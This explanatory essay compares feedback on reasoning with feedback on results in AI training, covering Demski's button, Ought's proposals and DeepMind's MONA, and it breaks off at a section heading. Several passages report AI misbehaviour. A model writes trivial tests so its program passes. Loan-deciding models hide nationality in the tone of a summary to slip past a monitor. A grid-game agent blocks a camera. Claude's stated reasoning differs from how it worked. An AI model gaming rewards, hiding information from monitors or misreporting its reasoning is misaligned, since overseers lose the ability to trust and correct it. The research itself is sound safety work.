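# Feedback on reasoning and feedback on results, and whether overseers can themselves be overseen

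## What does it mean to judge how an answer was reached?

Anyone who teaches a pupil or trains a machine can correct the learner's conclusion or the reasoning behind it. The two corrections mostly agree, because sound reasoning tends to produce right answers. They disagree in a well-known example of bad arithmetic, in which a pupil simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom. The answer is right, but the method is wrong. On 16/65 it gives 1/5, when the true value is close to 1/4.

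*Output feedback* judges only the answer or result, so a teacher giving it would tick a right answer that a pupil reached through faulty working. *Process feedback* judges how the learner produced the answer, so a teacher who read the same pupil's working would give it a cross. Machine-learning researchers also call output feedback outcome supervision. When process feedback scores the separate steps of a model's reasoning, they call it process supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses this term.

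*Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) retells a story about Haim Shapira, who wrote a popular book on game theory. In front of a class, he cancelled the 6s in 64/16 to get 4. Nobody spoke for a minute, and then one student objected. (Shalosh B. Ekhad is the name under which the mathematician Doron Zeilberger publishes his computer's work.) The article recommends the example to teachers whose students complain about getting no credit for a right answer. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which this method works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A student who knew nothing about fractions except this method could get full marks on an exam made up of those four if only the answers were graded.

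AI models do something similar. *ContextRL* (2026) shows a model answering a multiple-choice question about a picture of two pairs of magnets. It picks the correct option but misreads the first pair as attracting, north pole to south pole, when the picture has two south poles facing each other. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders checked solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems from models, including DeepSeek-R1, that were trained on their final answers. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. The usual training reward for such problems depends only on the final answer, so, as *FAPO* (2025) points out, a flawed solution that reaches the right answer gets as much credit as a flawless one.

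### The basic terms

The fraction example is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule or program that a learner may come to rely on when it predicts or acts. "Strike out the shared digit" is a hypothesis about simplifying fractions, and "divide top and bottom by a common factor" is a rival one. A *prior* is the weight a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees any evidence. In the standard (Bayesian) account of learning, evidence then shifts the weights by a fixed rule:

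odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one hypothesis ÷ its probability under the other)

Both hypotheses predict the right value with certainty on the four lucky fractions, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value. A learner that began by favouring digit-striking therefore still favours it after four perfect marks, and output feedback will not change that until the learner meets a fraction like 16/65. A teacher who tells the pupil that digits don't cancel settles the question immediately, because that comment is about the hypothesis itself.

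Few real systems keep a list of hypotheses. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a huge collection of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the outputs. Here, "hypothesis" loosely means whatever rule those numbers carry out. Nobody wrote that rule down, and there is no simple way to read it from the numbers.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts and receives a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists how a system should "learn from consequences" among the field's central questions. The consequence can be a reward for the final result or for each good step along the way, so reinforcement learning works with feedback on either results or reasoning.

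A *language model* is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. Its *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), breaking a complex task into small steps in this way can make the model more accurate, and the steps can indicate how it arrived at its answer. The second benefit is less certain than the first, for reasons discussed below.

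An *overseer* is a person or system whose judgement someone uses to train, correct or stop another system. A teacher is one, and so is a program that grades another program's work. The *object level* is the part of a system that produces answers, and the *meta-level* is the part that judges or adjusts it. A pupil does object-level work when adding up a column of figures, and meta-level work when deciding whether to keep trusting the method.

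### Three different things called "process"

Different people who recommend judging the process may mean the steps a model writes down, the computation that produced those steps, or the design of the whole system. An overseer has to do different work to judge each of these.

The written steps are the easiest to inspect, since they are text. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a grade-school word problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A mistake counted as major if the step contained wrong information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing that step. The researchers then measured how often solutions with a *correct* final answer contained a major mistake. They cared about those cases because a wrong step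 tends to stay hidden when the final answer is right, whereas anyone can filter out a wrong answer.

So this kind of overseer needs the text and enough knowledge of the subject to follow it. This can be difficult even in school arithmetic, where Uesato and colleagues threw out about a fifth of their annotations because the annotator agreed too little with others or the problem was ambiguous.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that two paths ran in parallel inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One estimated the rough size of the sum, the other worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. An overseer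 who graded that explanation would have approved a sound procedure that the model had not used.

In less innocent cases on the same page, Claude was asked for the cosine of a large number and sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When the question included a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, producing steps that would lead to the hinted value. Written steps are therefore evidence about the computation, and often decent evidence, but they are separate from it. The gap between the written steps and the computation may also be widening. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the models now do more of their thinking internally, without putting it into words, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way.

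To judge the computation, an overseer would have to see and understand the *activations*, the long lists of numbers a network calculates between reading its input and producing its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that attempts to translate activations into English. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a passage of English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training favours passages that allow an accurate rebuild.

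In one test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated investigator to find it. The investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and under 3% without it, which is real progress, though the success rate is still low. The tool's passages can also be wrong, sometimes mentioning details that were never in the text the model was reading. These errors are easy to catch, but a false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to check. Nobody knows what a given activation "really" means, so nobody can mark a translation as true or false. Although the tool is used to examine process, it is therefore trained with feedback on output, based on whether the activation can be rebuilt from the translation.

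The remaining sense of "process" concerns how people put a system together. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) calls a system process-based when its builders supervise the reasoning steps directly and divide the task in a way humans can understand. Ought, a research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had launched many similar telescopes and counted the successes.

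An overseer of a design needs to know what each part is for, and needs more than a label on a diagram as evidence that the part does that job. Ought warns of this with the example of MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero has three networks, one of which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But its makers trained all three together to maximise reward and to be consistent with one another, so the "world model" only has to be useful to the other two networks and need not represent the world in a way a person would recognise.

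### Judging a decision before or after the fact

Actions in the world can also be judged either in hindsight, by their results, or in foresight, by what was known at the time. If a company launches a product against all the available evidence and makes a fortune, the decision was excellent in hindsight but reckless in foresight. Ought applies this distinction to an AI business adviser. The adviser's trainers could reward it for decisions that later earn good returns, or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly.

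Judging in foresight is often called process supervision, a term that has caused confusion. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, needed a 7,000-word exchange with the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky to work out what Karnofsky meant by it. Byrnes had assumed that the idea was to limit how much hidden thinking the AI does, which may well be Ought's version. In Karnofsky's version, the AI can brainstorm for five hours where nobody can see its thoughts, as long as it has no contact with the outside world, and then propose sending a certain email. The supervisor must grade the proposal on how good it looks in advance, and no training signal may depend on what happens after someone sends the email.

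Whether this is process feedback depends on which piece of work is being judged. The email is one step in a longer project, so grading it before anyone knows how the project turns out is a judgement of the process by which the project gets done. But the email is also the output of the five hours of brainstorming, and the supervisor has learned nothing about how the AI came up with it. Grading with foresight removes the reward for lucky or ill-gotten results but doesn't reveal the AI's reasoning. Byrnes also expects the grading itself to cause some trouble, with the AI's explanations of its proposals gradually growing more elaborate and turning into subtle manipulation of the auditors.

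### A spectrum with most systems in the middle

Ought treats process and outcome as two ends of a scale, and illustrates the scale with a question-answering system. At the outcome end, engineers train a single neural network to turn questions into answers, adjusting the whole network according to how good the answers are. At the process end, they train several networks separately. One turns a question into web searches, another picks relevant extracts from the results, and another condenses a long answer into a short one. Each network learns from human demonstrations of its own task or from human feedback on it, so a person can judge, for example, whether a search query was sensible.

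WebGPT, an earlier system from OpenAI, falls somewhere between judging the process and judging the result. Ought describes it as following the process-based plan, except that it does not imitate human searches. Instead, it learns whatever ways of searching lead to highly rated final answers. A person can still read its queries, but a query counts as good if it leads to a highly rated answer, whether or not it makes sense to the reader.

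Purely process-based systems are hard to find. Even for the small network that writes search queries, training sets the internal numbers to whatever makes the network as a whole work well. Ought concedes that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent for this reason. *Can we safely automate alignment research* observes that most real-world evaluation also mixes the two. One can judge research, for example, by looking at the paper or at the process that produced it.

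### Who judges the judge?

Whoever gives process feedback can be wrong about which methods are valid. In the earlier example of the pupil and the fraction, suppose the teacher who reads the working also believes that digits cancel. When the pupil strikes out the sixes in 16/65 and writes 1/5, the teacher gives full marks for method. The pupil is now worse off than under a teacher who looked only at answers, because that teacher would at least have marked 1/5 wrong. The school could appoint an inspector to check how teachers mark, but the inspector could hold the same mistaken belief.

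The same thing can happen inside a single machine. If one part of a system applies feedback about the reasoning, that part needs checking too, and so does any part added to check it. This is the *regress of oversight*. Abram Demski notes in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) that the easiest way to build process feedback is to have a separate meta-level oversee the rest of the system, but that nothing then oversees the meta-level. Demski asks instead for *whole-process feedback*, which is process feedback that can reach every adaptable part of a system, including the part that receives and applies the feedback.

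## Why judge the reasoning when the result can be measured?

Checking a pupil's working on a fractions problem takes longer than checking the answer, and it helps only if the teacher is right about fractions. Checking an AI system's reasoning is much more expensive, because it means paying people who know the subject to read thousands of solutions. When the result is cheap to measure, judging the reasoning as well needs a good justification.

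Researchers have given several reasons to judge the reasoning even when the result can be measured. Measured results can't rule out some mistaken hypotheses, however many are collected. Some results arrive too late to be useful or are easy to fake. And an AI rewarded for results can learn schemes that its trainers would have rejected if asked.

### Mistakes that no result exposes

One well-chosen fraction, such as 16/65, is enough to expose a pupil who strikes out digits. Other mistakes are harder to expose, because the mistaken hypothesis predicts the feedback at least as well as the correct one does. Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, discusses a system that learns from rewards and builds a model of where they come from. Its designers want it to learn that reward tracks what the user values, but the reward comes from a button that the user presses. If the user presses it by accident,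 or because the system has fooled them, the reward still arrives. Only the hypothesis that reward comes from the button predicts the reward in these cases.

Some made-up numbers show how quickly a small advantage grows. Suppose the button hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 0.99 and the values hypothesis gives it 0.95. Each observation then multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, in favour of the button. Over 100 observations this comes to

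(0.99 ÷ 0.95)^100 ≈ 62

so the odds have moved about 62 to 1 towards the wrong hypothesis. A designer could try to prevent this by starting the system off with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the user's values. That head start lasts for 167 observations. After 200, the button is ahead by almost 4 to 1.

More feedback of the same kind only makes this worse. More careful feedback helps up to a point. If users never made mistakes and could not be fooled, the odds would stay where they started, as they do with the four lucky fractions. Feedback can't improve the intended hypothesis's odds beyond that, because the reward really does come from the button.

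Demski sees the same problem with manipulation. A system could learn the hypothesis that people's values are whatever their feedback indicates, which predicts the feedback very well. Under that hypothesis, tricking someone into approving is as good as pleasing them.

Process feedback can settle the matter by letting the user of a Bayesian system set the weight of "reward comes from the button" to zero, however well that hypothesis has predicted so far. The system must treat this feedback as a correction to the hypothesis, not as something else to predict. If users could only show disapproval by pressing the button less often, the button hypothesis would predict that too.

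This claim has been argued for but not proved. Demski wrote without qualification that feedback on answers can't eliminate manipulation or *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. When a reader asked for a source, Demski admitted to looking for one and not finding it, and gave the reasoning about the button instead. The arithmetic holds if a system weighs both hypotheses. But a neural network keeps no list of hypotheses, and only experiments can show whether training would lead one to anything like the button hypothesis.

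Demski points out that the remedy has a weakness too, because rejecting one bad hypothesis can strengthen a similar one. Suppose a system gives 60% of its weight to the button hypothesis, 38% to the user's values and 2% to a variant of the button hypothesis, "reward comes from the wire behind the button". If the user rejects the button hypothesis, the remaining weights have to add up to 100%, so the user's values rise to 95% and the wire hypothesis rises from 2% to 5%. The wire hypothesis predicts rewards as well as the button hypothesis did, so it overtakes the user's values after another 72 observations.

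A person correcting such a system would have to find and reject every bad hypothesis separately, unless the system could generalise from one rejection to similar hypotheses. A later section discusses a proposal for systems that accept correction at every level. People would also need tools to see the hypotheses, and Demski thinks it unrealistic to expect useful process feedback without such tools.

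### Results that arrive too late or are easy to fake

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought began their case for process feedback with the tasks people would most like AI to help with, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over several decades. By the time anyone can check such a forecast, it is no longer needed. Government policy and research on making AI safe have the same problem. Results come quickly when the task is to keep people watching videos, persuade someone in a short conversation or design toxic molecules. If trainers rely on results, AI will therefore get good at persuasion well before it gets good at policy.

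A person can judge the steps of a slow task without waiting for the result. Ought gives the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements. The researcher settles which kind of iron and which benefit the question is about, searches for papers, and checks whether each study was a randomised trial, had subjects who resembled the person asking, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The researcher then discards the studies that fail and combines the rest. Someone can check each of these steps the same afternoon. The approach only works for tasks that people can divide into short pieces that make sense on their own, and Ought calls this the fundamental problem in building a process-based system.

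Ought also expects capable systems to game the measures used to train them. Nobody knows how to specify an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so trainers have to use measures of whether things *seem* good. If tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to raise the score, a capable enough system will eventually do that. Ought hopes that people who understand what each part of a system does, and why it should do that well, can avoid relying on such scores.

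Ought concedes that *end-to-end training*, which adjusts all the parts of a system together to improve one final score, almost always achieves the best score. Computer vision and language processing both started out with structured systems, which end-to-end systems replaced. Ought says that the structured systems are now much worse and that nobody knows how to make them competitive. It also expects strong pressure to train most systems end-to-end eventually.

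Ought suggests that process-based systems could resist that pressure by checking their own changes. One part would propose changes and give reasons for them, and another would reject any change that improved the final score but left some component without a clear role.

One reader who commented on Ought's post asked why the people running a system would install such an evaluator when they would be under pressure to improve the final score. The same reader thought economics was more likely to keep a system's parts separate. For example, a company building a robot arm could probably save money by combining a general-purpose vision network with a general-purpose movement network instead of training one network for the whole job.

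Another reader doubted that a system made of many understandable steps is easy to understand as a whole. Knowing what outcome a system was trained for, and in what environment, may help you guess how it will fail better than reading thousands of lines of hand-written code would. On this view, people should spend their limited supervision on describing the desired outcome better. That is a fair point about tasks with a measurable outcome, but it helps little with the vaccine forecast.

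Byrnes objects to the word "process", calling it "almost a shell game", because each step that an AI proposes is the output of thinking that nobody saw. The AI could spend its thinking time planning an escape, then propose whatever steps would help it escape. In Byrnes's view, trainers need a plan for making sure that the proposals show everything important, rather than just hoping that they do.

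How much this matters depends on the size of the steps. An AI that thinks for an hour between proposals has plenty of room to plot, while a small network that only writes search queries has very little. Ought includes limits on hidden computation in its case, but Byrnes replies that an AI with so little room to think probably couldn't do much useful work either.

### Process and outcome in people

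Psychologists have compared the two kinds of feedback in people by varying what someone has to answer for. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that having to justify a judgement improves people's thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares more about how they reach a judgement than about what they decide. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to drift towards its view. Training gives a language model thousands of chances to learn what its overseer likes, so it may be hard to reproduce the condition in which the audience's views are unknown.

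The review favours judging the process, but a large experiment on forecasters found an advantage for judging outcomes. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their way of thinking, both or neither. Forecasters held accountable in any way did better than those who weren't. Those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for their thinking, and the gap grew over time.

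Forecasters who answered for their reasoning rather than their results shared more useful knowledge, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Those who answered for both made better forecasts than the first group and shared knowledge better than forecasters who answered only for results.

A forecasting tournament is close to ideal for output feedback. The questions resolve within months, the scoring is objective, and the forecasters can't change the events they are forecasting. No list of good habits contains everything that makes a good forecaster, and people held accountable for accuracy can discover the rest. So the experiment is evidence against the view that process feedback is better in general. It doesn't test Ought's claim about forecasts over decades, which would take a very long time to test.

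### Approval in advance

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop training on human ratings, proposed in 2014 to leave results out of the feedback. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the proposal using a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If an action served a goal but Hugh would hate it, an AI pursuing that goal might still take it, whereas Arthur would rank it last. Arthur's choices are still limited by Hugh's judgement, because the action Hugh rates highest isn't always the best one.

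In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward for behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps. An early step can look innocent and make sense only as preparation for a later one, so an overseer who checks each step separately may never notice the hack.

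In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes each action towards the highest value of

reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

This means that a payoff at the end of a task strengthens every earlier action that helped to bring it about, including any preparation for a hack. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", pushes each action towards the highest value of

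reward now + the overseer's approval of this action

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and the overseer has to make it without seeing what happens next. Although the training is short-sighted, an agent can still learn to prepare for the future, as long as the overseer can see why the preparation is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when it takes an action, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the present situation and the overseer's approval of that action, but not later situations or rewards. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to influence all of them. MONA agents therefore still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. The theorem also covers only incentives, so an agent could still carry out a long hack by accident or out of habit from earlier training.

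### Three tests of MONA

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave the same feedback to agents under ordinary training and agents under MONA. The only difference was whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on programming problems. It first wrote ten tests for a program, and a second language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed.

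Ordinary training goes wrong here because it rewards the total score. The test-writing score counts for a tenth as much as the programming score. Suppose a good set of tests scores 0.1 and the program then passes 60% of them, for a total of 0.7. Ten copies of one very easy test also score 0.1, because they are all correct, and a program that passes them all brings the total to 1.1. Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing stage only for its own score, which is 0.1 either way, so it gives the model no incentive to write the easy tests.

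The models behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, a model facing the task of sorting a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program simply returned whatever list it received. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary training produced higher scores on the models' own tests, while MONA produced much better programs according to a separate set of good tests. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.)

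In the next experiment, on hidden reasoning, a model read a made-up loan application, wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's finances pointed to the correct decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

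Models under ordinary training scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties from the monitor. They had learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the summary. One summary described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the new summary described the same finances as leaving "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities sharply lowered the ordinary models' scores but didn't affect those of the MONA models, which reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

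In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor *rewarded* mentions of nationality. The ordinary model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. So avoiding the monitor's penalty doesn't explain the code. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, and that training built on this tendency.

This experiment matters for process feedback generally because the ordinary models received such feedback. A monitor scored one of their steps, the written summary, and the summary passed. Training still rewarded the models for the final decision, and that reward also reinforced the way they wrote summaries. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves behind whatever it can't kill. A later section covers other researchers' measurements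 of how much step-by-step scoring improves a model's answers.

The team also tried basing the approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used its score as the approval, instead of a language model's opinion of the summary. The hack came back, because the model learned to write in a tone that swayed the fixed copy. This is a practical difficulty for MONA, since results are the easiest source of step-by-step scores. If an overseer watched the whole task and approved each step according to the final reward, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

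The last experiment used a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes and score two points. This closely resembles Demski's button, because the measured reward and the intended one differ only when the agent interferes with the measurement.

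Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from the DeepMind team's released data, then tested a more realistic overseer. In the original experiment, approval came from a program that knew the intended solution perfectly. Heath replaced that program with two simple statistical models trained on examples to recognise intended behaviour and hacking.

| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the intended task |
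|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The bottom row is weak evidence that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer. The agent mostly failed at the task, and as Heath says, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. With longer training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera.

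Farquhar and colleagues had tested imperfect approval more simply, by adding random errors to the perfect overseer's scores. Agents then needed to look further ahead to do well, but even with large errors, they did the task without hacking at some planning distance. Random errors are probably easier to handle than a real overseer's mistakes, which would tend to go in the same direction each time, like those of a teacher who thinks that digits cancel. An agent could learn to exploit such mistakes.

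### Plans the overseer can't appreciate

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder, but by the end of the game they could see that it was brilliant. An overseer who had to approve it in advance would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. Where the reward is imperfect, a surprising plan with a high score may be brilliant or may be a hack, and the overseer can't always tell which. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, whose hacks people could still mostly catch and fix. They intended it for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect.

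Christiano described the same choice in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and lose a wide range of things the AI could have done for them.

A better overseer would reduce the loss. Farquhar and colleagues point out that evaluating a plan is usually easier than making one, and that the approval can come from a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders in a market can know things that the overseer doesn't. In the loan experiment, they might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

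Byrnes thinks the loss could be so great that a powerful AI trained this way would achieve nothing significant. The AI cares only about how its next step looks to an auditor. Byrnes compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will read the draft and choose heaven or hell for them. Like that employee, the AI has no interest in whether the project succeeds, so all the pressure towards success has to come from the auditor.

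Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The auditor would need to recognise this as the one useful email among thousands of similar ones, which could require redoing much of the project. Gathering information is even harder to audit. If the AI asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules, the auditor cannot tell whether it really is unsure.

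Byrnes agrees that the method stops trainers from unknowingly rewarding an AI for small grabs at power until it makes large ones. The estimated loss of capability assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and Byrnes warns that the estimate may not apply to language models. For the AIs of 2023, Byrnes thought the method might cause no loss of capability, or even a gain.

Designers can recover some of the lost ability by letting rewards reinforce actions only a few steps back. In the camera game, agents usually performed better the further ahead they looked, until they began to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could look further ahead before they started to hack. Outside a game, nobody knows in advance how many steps a hack will take, so designers would have to make a deliberately low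 estimate.

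## How are the steps of a model's reasoning scored?

MONA requires an overseer to approve every step, which takes a lot of reading. Training a language model can involve far more solutions than people could check, so researchers usually train another model, called a *reward model*, to predict how a person or an answer key would judge each solution.

Bista gives formulas for the two basic kinds of reward, which in words are:

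outcome reward = 1 if the final answer passes the check, 0 if it fails

process reward = score of step 1 + score of step 2 + … + score of the last step

An *outcome reward model* takes a problem and a whole solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A *process reward model* takes the problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step, usually between 0 and 1. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that an outcome reward model is formally a process reward model that treats the whole solution as one step.

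Both kinds of reward model learn from labelled examples. The penalty for a score is −log(score) if the label is "correct" and −log(1 − score) if the label is "incorrect". A score of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11 if the label is "correct" and 2.3 if it is "incorrect", so confident mistakes get large penalties. Whole solutions are easy to label because a program can compare the final answers with an answer key. But an answer key doesn't cover the steps of a particular solution, so much of the research on process reward models is about where to get the step labels.

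### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label the steps. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the right final answer but no worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

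The team mostly chose solutions to label that had a wrong final answer but a high score from its current reward model. The reward model had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these, so the labels were likely to help improve it. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

Labelling stopped at the first mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains why later steps are hard to label. If one step calculates x = 2 when x is really 3, the next steps may follow logically from the wrong value, and people can reasonably disagree about whether those steps are correct.

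A reward model trained on all these labels still makes mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. A model's solution counted five ways out of 30 for the bags to end up with the same contents, a probability of 1/6. But Bob can return either of two balls of the colour that Alice moved, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. Lightman and colleagues list this among the errors that their reward model missed.

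### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a calculation. They cut a solution off after the step in question, had a language model finish it eight times, and compared the eight final answers with the answer key:

soft score = number of correct continuations ÷ number of continuations

If six of the eight continuations reach the correct answer, the step scores 0.75. The step can also be given a hard score, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on the hard scores because this was more convenient, and found little difference in the results.

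To check the scores, they also labelled 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard score agreed with the human label up to 86% of the time. Agreement fell as they added more continuations, probably because a bad step had more chances to lead to the right answer by luck.

The method needs a lot of computation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, give the example of a ten-step solution, which needs 10 × 8 = 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation by searching for the first error, testing the middle of the solution to find which half contains it and then repeating the test on that half. This search can find the first error among 16 steps with four tests instead of 16.

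A larger problem is that the score depends on what happens after the step. For the pupil who strikes out the 6s in 16/64, every sensible continuation ends at 1/4, so the invalid step scores a perfect 1. On hard problems, a correct step can score too low because, as *GenPRM* (2025) notes, the model may fail to reach the right answer from it.

### Correct steps and promising steps

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the share of sampled continuations that succeed estimates how likely a solution is to succeed from a given step. That is what a *value model* estimates, whereas a process reward model should judge whether the step itself is correct. Yuan and colleagues use a third measure, *progress*, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it.

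Some made-up numbers show how far these measures can differ:

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem accurately | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | Yes | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Strikes out the 6s in 16/64 | No | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |

The last two columns may be better for someone who only wants more right answers, but judging whether the reasoning is sound requires the column on correctness. A reward for progress would encourage the last step.

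In practice, the measures often agree. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels most steps by comparing the success rates before and after the step. When people reviewed 450 of these labels, they changed 46, or about 10%.

### Testing the judges

To find out which step labels produce good judges, researchers needed solutions in which experts had already located any errors. Zheng and colleagues built a test called ProcessBench from 3,400 such solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. The judge has to find the earliest error in each solution or conclude that there isn't one.

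The experts had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but Zheng and colleagues still threw out about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed in their assessment. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing an error rose from 3.5% for the school problems to 51.8% for the hardest olympiad set.

A judge's score on ProcessBench, called F1, combines its accuracy on flawed solutions (A) with its accuracy on sound ones (B):

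F1 = 2 × A × B ÷ (A + B)

A judge that approves every solution is right about all the sound ones but none of the flawed ones, so its F1 score is 0. On the hardest set, one reward model found the error in 29.8% of flawed solutions and approved 86.1% of sound ones, for an F1 of 44.3.

Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to compare reward models trained on three kinds of step label:

| Source of step labels | Training examples | School problems | Hardest olympiad set | Average of all four sets |
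|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

Sampled continuations gave the best labels for school problems and by far the worst for olympiad problems. This fits the explanation above, because a model can usually finish an easy solution from a correct step but often fails to finish a hard one. The bottom two rows give the fairest comparison, because those reward models learned from the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, so some of their advantage may come from that difference.

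The two automatic methods also work well as a check on each other. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both methods found the error in the same place. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on that portion did about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

### Step scores from outcome labels

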